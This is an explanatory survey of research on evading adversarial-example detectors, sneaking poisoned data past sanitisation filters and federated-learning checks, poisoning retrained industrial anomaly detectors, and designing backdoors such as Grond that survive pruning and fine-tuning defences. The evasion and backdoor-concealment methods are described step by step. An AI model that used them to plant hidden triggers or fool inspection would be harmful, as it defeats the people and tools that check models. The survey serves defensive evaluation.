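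The weighted sum moves the image along a + λb. This step makes progress of 1 − 0.6λ against the classifier and λ − 0.6 against the detector. Both are positive only if λ lies between 0.6 and about 1.67. Below that range the image becomes more suspicious, and above it the image moves back towards its correct label. If the detector's slope is ten times as steep later in the search, the workable range becomes 0.06 to 0.167. This doesn't overlap with the first range, so no fixed λ works at both points.

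Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical result "perturbation waste". The attack can change the image only by a limited amount, and it uses so much of that perturbation to pass the detector by a wider margin than necessary that too little is left to change the label.

Their first remedy is to work on one goal at a time. The attack takes a step against the classifier if it doesn't yet give the target label, and against the detector otherwise. This way, the attack uses none of the permitted change on a goal the image already meets. But when the two directions are nearly opposite, each step undoes the one before.

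Their second remedy removes from each step the part that affects the other goal. For a step against the classifier, this gives

$$d = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b = (1, 0) + 0.6\,(-0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.64,\ 0.48)$$

The new direction is at right angles to b, since 0.64 × (−0.6) + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. The detector's score therefore stays the same to first order, and its curvature changes it only slightly over a short step. The attack still makes 0.64 units of progress against the classifier. A step against the detector works the same way with the roles swapped. If the classifier's and detector's directions were exactly opposite, nothing would be left of the step.

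Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four detectors that nobody had broken. The first plants decoy patterns in the classifier, which attacks tend to find, and then checks for traces of them. The second trains another network on the classifier's internal activity. The third compares the classifier's output with that of a twin network that receives a transformed version of the image. The fourth examines the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from detecting messages hidden in pictures.

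They set each detector to flag 5% of harmless images. These are the evasive success rates for changes of at most 0.01 per pixel:

| Detector | As first published | One goal at a time | Orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy patterns | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Internal activity | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Twin network | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

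With the more usual limit of 0.031, about 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, orthogonal steps reached 100% against all four.

The figures for the internal-activity detector show that the more sophisticated method isn't always the better one. An evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack at the smaller limit would have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly. Their result for the neighbouring-pixel detector is less direct than the rest, because they rebuilt the detector with a small neural network in place of the original decision rule and tested only the simpler of its two feature sets.

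### Gradients that mislead the evaluator

All of these attacks rely on the gradient to lead them towards an adversarial example. A defence can disrupt the gradient, sometimes by accident, so that an attack fails even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full access. They found that seven owed their apparent strength to misleading gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially.

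They found three causes. Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the gradient from the next. Others feed an image through a network so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack but only 30% under the new one, which is less than adversarial training achieves without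 the encoding. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

For defences that use randomness, the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. For very deep computations, they rewrote the problem so the search no longer had to pass through every step.

One of the nine papers proposed a way to recognise altered images, though its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. The method measures how the distances between an image's internal features in the network and those of its nearest neighbours are distributed. The designers had tried an adaptive attack that added this measure to the loss. It never succeeded, because the gradient is computed with the current neighbours held fixed, while the image acquires new neighbours as the attack changes it.

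Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and made images that the classifier misread with high confidence. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The static attack did far better than the adaptive one, so the designers could not have learned anything about the detector from the adaptive attack's failure.

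The designers could have spotted the problem. Their attack could change the image as much as it liked, and an attacker with that freedom can always succeed, if necessary by turning the picture into a genuine picture of something else. A success rate of zero therefore meant that the search had got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of this kind:

- A single large gradient step works better than many small ones.
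- An attacker without access to the gradient does better than one who has it.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing a larger change doesn't raise the success rate.

The results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Adversarial images made on a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, with full access to the defended network, reduced it only to 80%.

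### Published adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers took the criticism seriously. The share of new defences whose designers tested them adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. But in that 2020 study, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques to attack thirteen defences from three leading conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Much the same has since happened to defences of language models.

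Often the designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what the new one required. Sometimes they ran the attack for too few steps. One defence combined several networks trained to disagree with each other, and its designers ran each attack for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%, taking 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack then reduced it to zero. The designers had run many attacks, but these were so similar that they all failed for the same reason.

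Several tests used a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues, who maximise the loss, call it consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence had a separate detector for each label and gave each image the label whose detector scored highest. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong labels, but it could do that by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the decision unchanged.

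A detector called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to an image and flags it if the logits shift in an unusual way. It catches common attacks because some stop as soon as the label flips, so a little noise flips it back, while others push the classifier to an abnormally high confidence, which the noise then reduces. The designers had tested the detector with an attack averaged over the noise, but that attack still produced images with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of a natural image from another class. The classifier misread every altered image, and the detector caught only 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged their new loss over the noise, the detector caught none.

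Another detector, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", requires an image to keep its label under noise and to lie close to the boundary with another label. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four losses, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

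One detector of altered speech recordings compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. The designers' attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording, which was again a sign of a faulty search. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected how the attack computed the expected start of the transcript, it always succeeded. It needed a change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

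One approach, the system with a detector for each label, did partly hold up. Its designers had trained the detectors on attacks against the detectors themselves, and they proposed two versions. In the first, an ordinary classifier picks the label and the detector for that label can reject the image. The designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, although only the one for the predicted label matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked each target label in turn, along with its detector, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The second version, which has no separate classifier, fell from 55% to 37%.

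Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could push these figures much lower. The design was simple, its gradients behaved normally, and running the attack longer and more often lowered them by only one more percentage point. But 37% is slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, so the detectors offered no advantage over adversarially training the classifier itself.

### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

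Adaptive testing is now a familiar requirement for image detectors, though not all designers make it central. *FeatureLens* (2025), which applies small classifiers to measured properties of an image, reports tests on known attacks, on generalisation from one attack to another, and on images designed to jailbreak a model. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text, and lists tests on the same data, different data and different attacks. Cross-attack tests can reveal that a detector has memorised the patterns of one attack, but they don't show how it performs when someone optimises an attack against its score.

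Other recent papers also test adaptive attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes one alongside its cross-attack results, and *GraphRectify* (2026), on moving a detector from one network to another, ends with attacks on the classifier and detector together. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) study adaptive attacks in *A Few Large Shifts*. Their detector relies on the fact that an adversarial change often grows suddenly at a few layers of the network. In their measurements, 87.5% of attacked images showed growth beyond the normal range at some layer, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes. The sudden growth clearly marks the attacks they measured, but an attacker who knows about it can add it to the loss and minimise it.

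How well an adaptive test is designed matters as much as whether one is run. The attack in *USAD* (2026) maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, with no adjustable weight between them. In the two-pixel example, equal weights work when the slopes are equal but fail when the detector's slope is ten times as steep. A low success rate for an attack like this could therefore mean that the detector is strong or that the two terms are badly balanced.

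Detectors of AI-generated images are simpler to attack because the attacker only needs a generated picture to pass as a photograph, with no conflicting second goal. *RAID* (2025) tested seven such detectors and found that they generally failed against attackers with full access to them. It also tested the images made to fool each detector on the other six. Attacks mostly carried over between detectors with related architectures. Among detectors built on CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, transferred attacks succeeded at least 77.6% of the time.

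Some detectors of AI-generated images need no training. They pass the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and check how closely the result matches the original. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked the autoencoder without using any particular detector's score. Changes of 3 or 4 brightness steps out of 255 were generally enough to make all three tested detectors perform no better than guessing. The attack worked best when the attacker used the same autoencoder as the detector.

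The best recent results come from training the detector on attacks against itself, the approach that partly held in 2020. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to fool the detector and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters in response. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images that fool the classifier and are also chosen to mislead the verifier. They reject an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too little probability, and they set the threshold to reject about 5% of harmless images.

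They then attacked the classifier and verifier together. The bypass rate below is the share of images that got past the verifier, out of those that had already fooled the classifier:

| Dataset | Projected gradient descent, at most 8/255 per pixel | Carlini–Wagner style attack, L2 distance at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% |
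| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The verifier thus stopped a little under half of the per-pixel attacks, substantially more than the older detectors stopped when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked them in the same way. Most of the gain came from the adaptive training. Two other per-pixel attacks, which they had not used in training, gave almost the same results, but one of these finishes with the same procedure used in training, so it is not a very independent check.

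The bypass rate leaves out attempts that failed to fool the classifier, so it can overstate the evasive success rate. If 80% of attempts fooled the classifier and 57% of those got past the verifier, the evasive success rate would be 46%.

Image size may explain part of why the verifier appears to collapse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but succeed on STL-10 in the second column. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. A limit of 3 therefore lets the attacker make a considerably larger change than the verifier saw in training. A full-size STL-10 image has 27,648 values, and the same per-pixel change gives a distance of about 5.2, so a limit of 3 is tighter than the 8/255 limit. The verifier seems to offer real but partial protection against changes of roughly the kind and size it was trained on, and little against larger ones.

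The designers also produced these figures themselves. In 2020, the per-label detectors lost 18 or 19 percentage points of accuracy when outsiders attacked them with a better loss function. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes detectors without guarantees as "routinely bypassed by adaptive adversaries" and proposes a mathematical guarantee instead. Other theoretical work suggests that reliably detecting altered images may be as hard as classifying them correctly.

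## Can poisoned training data pass the filters meant to remove it?

Unlike an altered image, which only has to fool a finished model, a poisoned training example first has to change the model. A few examples among thousands usually change it very little, so an attacker who can add only a few wants each one to have as much influence as possible. Because the most influential examples tend to be extreme, developers can defend against them by removing unusual examples before training, a step researchers call data sanitisation. These filters mainly target poison that makes the model worse in general, not poison that plants a backdoor.

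### Damage against concealment

Suppose 100 clean measurements have a mean of 0 and a filter removes every point more than 2 away from 0. Three poison points at 10 would move the mean to 30/103, or about 0.29, but the filter removes all three. Three poison points at 2 pass the filter and move the mean to 6/103, or about 0.058, so the filter reduces the damage by four fifths but doesn't stop the attack.

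Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, write this trade-off into the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

W is the damage that the poison point x_c does to the trained model, Λ measures how easily a detector would notice the point, and the weight φ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for concealment. In the example, let Λ be the squared distance from zero. An attacker placing three points at x then maximises 3x/103 − φx², which gives x = 3/(206φ). With φ = 0.001, x is 14.6 and the filter removes the points. With φ = 0.01, x is 1.46 and the points pass, but they move the mean by only 0.042. The ideal weight is about 0.0073, which puts the points at the filter's threshold of 2, but the attacker can find this weight only by knowing or guessing the threshold.

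Frederickson and colleagues mainly used a penalty that is zero while the poison point lies within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour in the data and infinite beyond that. The attacker therefore adjusts the distance limit instead of φ. They also tried a smoother penalty based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, but the search often got stuck because that neighbour changes abruptly as the point moves.

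Frederickson and colleagues started from a 2015 attack on LASSO, a linear model that ignores less useful features by setting their weights to zero. The attack pushed every poison point to the edge of a permitted region whose size the attacker chose arbitrarily. They made two poison points for each of three datasets (emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress), mixed them with 40 genuine examples and ran four standard outlier detectors. Three of the four gave the poison points the highest outlier scores on every dataset. When the attack included the penalty, with a distance limit of 1, the poison points rarely had the highest score and usually scored far lower.

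One experiment measured the damage on artificial data with 50 clean points and one poison point. Without a filter, the poison point cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With filters that removed any point farther than 1, 3 or 5 from its nearest neighbour, the attack could lower accuracy only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% respectively, so each filter prevented roughly three quarters of the damage. The strictest filter did hardly better than the loosest, and a strict filter is more likely to discard genuine data when conditions change. When the attacker's own distance limit exceeded the filter's, the attack did no damage.

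On the three real datasets, suspicion scores generally rose as the attacker loosened the limit. Frederickson and colleagues did not report the loss of accuracy on those datasets, so they measured only the concealment side of the trade-off there.

### Moving the filter itself

The filter in the example had a fixed threshold, but developers often compute the threshold from the data they are filtering, which includes the poison. Suppose the 100 clean points have a standard deviation of 1 and the filter removes everything more than two standard deviations from the mean. Without poison, the limit is again 2.

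An attacker now adds three points at 100 and three at 30. The mean of all 106 points is 3.7 and their standard deviation is 17.2, so the filter's upper limit rises to about 38, mostly because of the points at 100. The filter removes those points but keeps the ones at 30, which move the mean of the remaining data to 90/103, or 0.87. That is 15 times the shift caused by the three points at 2.

Removing a fixed share of the data avoids this trick, since a filter that discards the six most extreme points removes all six poisoned ones. But an attacker can also move the centre from which a filter measures distance. Suppose a filter checks only new points and accepts anything within 2 of the current mean. The attacker adds three points at the upper limit, the developer recomputes the mean, and the attacker repeats the step at the new limit. If no clean data arrive in the meantime, the mean has moved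 by 2 after 59 rounds and the filter accepts values up to 4. The attacker has then added 177 points to the original 100, so this approach requires either a lot of poison or a system that soon discards its old data.

### Five filters, three attacks

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters on tasks with two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each filter removes the 5% of examples in each class that it scores as most suspicious. The scores measure different things:

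- The **L2** filter uses the distance from the centre of the example's class.
- The **slab** filter uses the same distance, but only along the line that joins the two class centres.
- The **loss** filter trains a model on all the data and uses the example's loss under that model.
- The **SVD** filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and measures how much of the example lies outside them.
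- The **nearest-neighbour** filter uses the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacker could add poison points equal to at most 3% of the number of clean points. The defender trained a support vector machine, here a linear model whose loss grows steadily as an example moves farther onto the wrong side of the boundary.

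Clustering poison points defeats the nearest-neighbour filter. If six poison points lie very close together, each has five close neighbours, however far the group is from the genuine data. Clustering also helps against the SVD and loss filters. A group of similar points can create one of the main directions of the data, and fitting a group during training reduces the total loss more than fitting a single stray point.

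Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison need not make it less damaging for this kind of model. Two distinct points, one per class and each copied many times, can produce any model that a scattered set of the same size could produce. In a support vector machine, this is because each poison point that incurs a loss pulls on the parameters in proportion to its position, so twenty copies of the average of twenty points have the same combined pull as the originals. The average also passes the filter if the region the filter accepts is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can evade this by adding a little noise to each copy.

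The L2 and slab filters are harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data can't move a class centre very far. Against them, Koh and colleagues treated the filters as constraints on the attack:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{test}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|,\;\; D_p \subseteq F$$

D_p is the set of poison points, D_c is the clean data, ε is the permitted share of poison, and F is the region that the filters accept. The defender learns the parameters θ̂ from the clean and poisoned data together. Such a constraint works like the infinite penalty that Frederickson and colleagues used.

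The search is slow because every change to the poison changes the trained model. The first attack estimates this effect with gradients. The other two first choose a harmful model, for example by training on the clean data plus some mislabelled test examples, and then look for poison that would lead the defender's training towards that model. Choosing the model first also helps against the loss filter, because the attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under it. The fastest attack reached 17% error on the Enron spam data in 27 seconds, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes.

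The table gives the highest test errors that Koh and colleagues reported with 3% poisoned data. They tested each attack against one filter at a time, and each figure is for the filter that limited the attack most.

| Dataset | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST) | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Dogs and fish (photographs) | 1.3% | 8% |
| All ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7.5% | 13.7% |
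| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |

Attacks designed without these filters in mind did much worse. An earlier version of the attack behind the 23.7% figure did not require a low loss under a harmful model, and it reached only 10.0% against the loss filter.

The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters contributed almost nothing. The L2 filter was essential, because without a limit on distance even a small amount of poison can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter explains much of the resistance of the dataset of 1s and 7s, where 1% poison raised the error to 4% without it. An earlier mathematical analysis had also shown that no attack with so little poison could do much harm on that dataset with the L2 and slab filters together. Filtering can therefore work when the classes are easy to separate. Koh and colleagues suspected that the two text datasets were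 more vulnerable because they have many more features and less clearly separated classes, but they left the question open.

Moving the filter made little difference at these levels of poison. On Enron, recomputing the class centres during the attack gained only a few percentage points. Recomputing mattered more when the attacker could add 30% poison to the 1s and 7s. The attack then raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 without recomputing. An older attack designed to move the class centres had raised the error by 39 points at that level.

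On the Enron data, 3% poison added about 21 percentage points of error. Koh and colleagues explain that the model minimises a loss with no upper limit, so a few badly fitted points can outweigh many well-fitted ones. If training could minimise the number of mistakes directly, 3% poison could add at most 3 points of error on the clean training data. But finding the model with the fewest mistakes is computationally very hard, so developers use substitutes such as this loss.

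Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or went through the data only once, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters. The poison only had to pass automatic checks, and a person might notice that a supposed email was a meaningless collection of words. All of these results are for linear models, and Koh and colleagues did not know whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks.

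### When the server sees only updates

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of a model on their own data. They send only the parameter changes to a server, which averages them and returns the new model. The server can't filter the training data because it never receives them. It can compare the parameter changes by distance or direction, and the attacker faces the same trade-off.

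In an invented example, a model has two parameters, eight honest participants each send the update (1, 0), and an attacker controls two more participants. If the attacker's participants both send (−1, 0), the average falls to (0.6, 0), but a server that rejects any update farther than 0.5 from the typical one removes theirs. If they both send (0.5, 0) instead, their updates pass but slow the model's progress by only a tenth.

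A server that checks only direction is instead vulnerable to very long updates. Suppose it accepts any update within 60 degrees of the typical one. The attackers can send (5, 8.66), which points exactly 60 degrees away but is ten times as long as an honest update. The average becomes (1.8, 1.73), so the attackers largely control how the model changes. If the server first shortens every update to length 1, the same attack moves the average only to (0.9, 0.17).

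That error is small for one round, but training takes many rounds, and the attackers can push in the same direction in each. Honest updates also differ because the participants have different data. A server with strict limits would reject some of them, and the model might then fail to learn from unusual but legitimate participants.

### Detectors that keep retraining

Repeated small steps don't always work, however. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors that monitor industrial plants. Developers retrain these detectors regularly because equipment and conditions change gradually, so an attacker has repeated chances to poison the training data.

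The detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm if its reconstruction of a sequence of sensor readings differed too much from the original. The attacker controlled one sensor in a scaled-down water treatment plant and wanted to report, for example, a low water level while the tank was full, so that the plant would keep filling it until it overflowed. To prepare for this, the attacker fed the detector false readings that moved step by step towards the planned ones.

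Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of choosing the steps. One used gradients to estimate how each false sequence would change the retrained detector. The other moved part of the way from the current readings to the planned ones. If that raised an alarm, it tried a smaller step, and once the detector accepted a step, it continued from there. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would be retrained.

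Kravchik and Shabtai tested ten attacks on recorded data from the plant, and none succeeded at full strength. Weaker versions of four attacks did get through, at between 34% and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these. The fourth had needed no poison, because its readings already stayed below the alarm threshold, and it failed when they halved the threshold.

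Several conditions worked against the attacker. The developers retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so each false reading had to pass the current detector. The retrained detector also had to keep accepting normal readings, or false alarms would reveal the attack. Most of the attacker's planned readings lay far outside the normal range. The sensors were also physically linked, since the flow into a tank affects its water level, but the attacker could falsify only one. In tests with artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data and sometimes exceeded it.

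A follow-up later that year considerably weakened this conclusion. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) applied essentially the same two methods to seven attacks on water-level sensors at the same plant. The table shows how many of the seven attacks the methods hid for each number of consecutive readings the autoencoder examined at once.

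| Readings per sequence | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial steps towards the planned readings | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient method | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With two readings per sequence, the simpler method needed between 1 and 11 poison samples for each attack. The detectors modelled three or four sensors, so adding a few sensors is not enough to stop poisoning in general.

The two studies are not directly comparable. In the follow-up, Kravchik and colleagues simulated the attacks by applying the recorded manipulations to normal data, because they didn't know the true readings during the original attacks. No simulated reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range, but some of the recorded attacks had gone well beyond that range. The earlier detector may therefore have resisted poisoning mainly because the attacks were so extreme.

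The follow-up also found two settings that make poisoning harder. Longer sequences usually forced the attacker to use more poison. With 30 readings per sequence, for example, the simpler method needed between 5 and 39 poison samples. A lower alarm threshold had a similar effect and made some attacks impossible. Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold from the default of 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this plant's data.

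## Can a backdoor evade every kind of inspection at once?

The filters in the last section examine training data, but a backdoor can also leave evidence in the finished model and in later inputs. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) sort this evidence into three spaces. In the input space, the trigger changes the image. In the feature space, the network's inner layers may represent triggered images differently from clean ones. In the parameter space, the backdoor's weights may make some neurons unusually sensitive to the trigger. A footprint is a measurable difference in any of these spaces. Attackers have repeatedly made one footprint smaller, and defenders have then looked for another.

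### From visible patches to internal features

The BadNets attack of 2017 uses a small fixed patch as its trigger. Blend, from the same year, faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image. Anyone who looks through the training images may notice either trigger, so the relevant measure is how much the trigger changes the image. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an average L2 distance of 2.84 for the BadNets patch, which changed at least one pixel by about 0.81 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

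In 2019, Neural Cleanse, the trigger search described in the first section, replaced this quantity with the size of the reconstructed pattern. A small patch makes that pattern unusually small, which reveals the backdoor.

WaNet (2021) made both quantities less useful by warping the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. The pixel changes depend on the picture, so no single small pattern reproduces the trigger. WaNet's L2 distance was 1.42, half that of the BadNets patch. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, had a distance of 0.53 and changed no pixel by more than about 5 brightness steps out of 255.

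Defenders could still measure how far apart clean and triggered images are in feature space. Activation clustering looks for two groups among the images of one class, since the network may recognise some by their content and others by the trigger. FeatureRE, a successor to Neural Cleanse, searches for a trigger in the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

The silhouette score is a standard measure of this separation. For image i, let aᵢ be the average distance to the other images in its own group (clean or poisoned) and bᵢ the average distance to the images in the other group. Then

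$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\, b_i)}$$

and the score is the average of sᵢ over all images. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and about 0 or lower if they overlap. For example, two clean images at 0 and 2 on a line and two poisoned ones at 10 and 12 give a score of 0.80. Moving the poisoned images to 1 and 3 lowers it to −0.25.

Xu and colleagues argue that attacks with nearly invisible triggers can be easier to notice in the feature space than BadNets or Blend, because a faint trigger needs more influential features to work. The silhouette scores don't support this for WaNet, which scored 0.38 with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, compared with 0.51 for BadNets and 0.47 for Blend. However, Xu and colleagues used a different measure, based on how strongly the features that seem to belong to the backdoor disturb the correct classification.

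In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi and colleagues (2023) designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images in the network's latent space. Both include some triggered training images with correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. They also use varied, weaker triggers during training and a stronger one at test time. With 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, Adap-Patch reduced the silhouette score, a measure of this separation, to 0.05, compared with 0.36 for BadNets. It still succeeded 92.2% of the time. But its full trigger changed the image by an L2 distance of 6.77, more than twice as much as the BadNets patch.

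This sequence is ordered by how the ideas respond to each other, not strictly by date. Activation clustering and the first well-known pruning defence both appeared in 2018, a year before Neural Cleanse.

### Evidence in the weights

A backdoored network has to respond to its trigger, whatever the trigger looks like. Defenders who inspect a network's parameters often examine channels, which are parts of a convolutional layer that each check every position in the image for the same small pattern.

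Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much the trigger alters a channel's output, averaged over a set D of clean images:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| f_k(x) - f_k(T(x)) \right\|_2$$

Here f_k(x) is the output of channel k for image x, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger. If the trigger changes one value in the channel's output by 3 and another by 4, and leaves the rest unchanged, that image contributes 5 to the average.

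WaNet changes the image less than BadNets but can change the network's internal response more. In the 5% models on CIFAR-10, the highest TAC in the last convolutional layer was 10.7 for WaNet and 3.9 for BadNets. TAC typically varied by about 17% between training runs, much less than this difference.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute TAC. The channel Lipschitz bound needs only the weights. In simplified form, for any two inputs u and v to the layer,

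$$\|g_k(u) - g_k(v)\|_2 \le \sigma_k\, \|u - v\|_2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma_k = \max_{z \neq 0} \frac{\|W_k z\|_2}{\|z\|_2}$$

where g_k is the channel's calculation and W_k the matrix of its weights. The bound σ_k is the most by which the channel can amplify a change in its input. A channel with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a bound of 5, so a change of length 0.1 can alter its output by at most 0.5. A faint trigger has to cause a large change in the network's answer, which gives defenders a reason to suspect channels with high bounds.

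The pruning method CLP deletes channels whose Lipschitz bound is unusually high. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method, corrects unusually large weights. Defences have thus moved from measuring the trigger's effect on images to measuring the sensitivity of individual parts of the network.

### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

Xu and colleagues examined 12 attacks and 17 defences: four pruning methods, five fine-tuning methods, five model detectors, two input detectors and one detector of poisoned training images. They tested all 12 attacks against the nine pruning and fine-tuning methods, but fewer against the detectors.

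The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for eight of the twelve attacks and for Grond, which Xu and colleagues designed. The model was ResNet18, a common convolutional network, and the default poisoning rate was 5%. The last column gives the lowest success rate after any single repair.

| Attack | No repair | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | Lowest after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
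| BadNets | 100% | 33.90% | 29.81% | 1.06% |
| Blend | 100% | 39.71% | 62.04% | 0.33% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 2.59% | 1.55% | 0.04% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 7.39% | 8.08% | 1.00% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67% | 66.10% | 33.34% | 1.19% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 84.53% | 64.19% | 23.98% |
| DFST | 100% | 28.44% | 9.24% | 0.00% |
| DFBA | 100% | 5.01% | 54.59% | 0.03% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 91.71% | 93.44% | 80.07% |

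The averages overstate how well some of the older attacks survive repair. Blend still succeeded every time after two of the fine-tuning methods, but two of the pruning methods reduced its success rate to under 1%. For 11 of the 12 attacks, at least one repair method left a success rate below 1.3%.

A defender wouldn't have needed to know which attack to expect, because FT-SAM alone reduced ten of the twelve to 5.3% or less, and the other two, Adap-Blend and Narcissus, to 22% and 24%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 3 percentage points in every case.

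This didn't carry over fully to larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, FT-SAM left Narcissus at 83% and AdvDoor, another attack that uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger, at 99%. Xu and colleagues had to shorten FT-SAM's training on this subset because its default setting reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%.

### Grond, an attack designed around pruning

Grond's attacker supplies a finished model and controls the data, the training and the weights. BadNets, Adap-Blend and Narcissus need much less access because their attackers only poison data. WaNet also assumes control of training, so Grond's advantage over WaNet doesn't come from access alone.

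The trigger is a single adversarial perturbation that works on many images. The attacker uses a separately trained network to compute a pattern that pushes images towards the target label while changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The attacker then adds this pattern to some training images of the target class without changing their labels. Because the pattern already resembles what a network associates with that class, the network trained on these images needs fewer conspicuous changes to learn it.

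The other component controls the weights. After each pass through the training data, the attacker computes the Lipschitz bounds and treats a channel as too conspicuous if

$$\sigma_k > \text{mean}(\sigma) + 3 \times \text{standard deviation}(\sigma)$$

within its layer. Its weights are then overwritten with the layer's average. In effect, the attacker repeatedly runs a pruning defence during training, and the backdoor ends up spread over many channels instead of a few.

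Both the trigger and the weight control matter. When random noise of the same size replaced the trigger, the attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time. On another convolutional architecture, InceptionNeXt, the attack's success rate after FT-SAM was 2.4% without the weight control and 92% with it.

Xu and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoor in the weights by poisoning data alone. They added triggered images from other classes to weaken the link between trigger and target. The most successful version worked 91% of the time before any defence but only 6% after CLP. This attack, at least, needed control over training to survive CLP.

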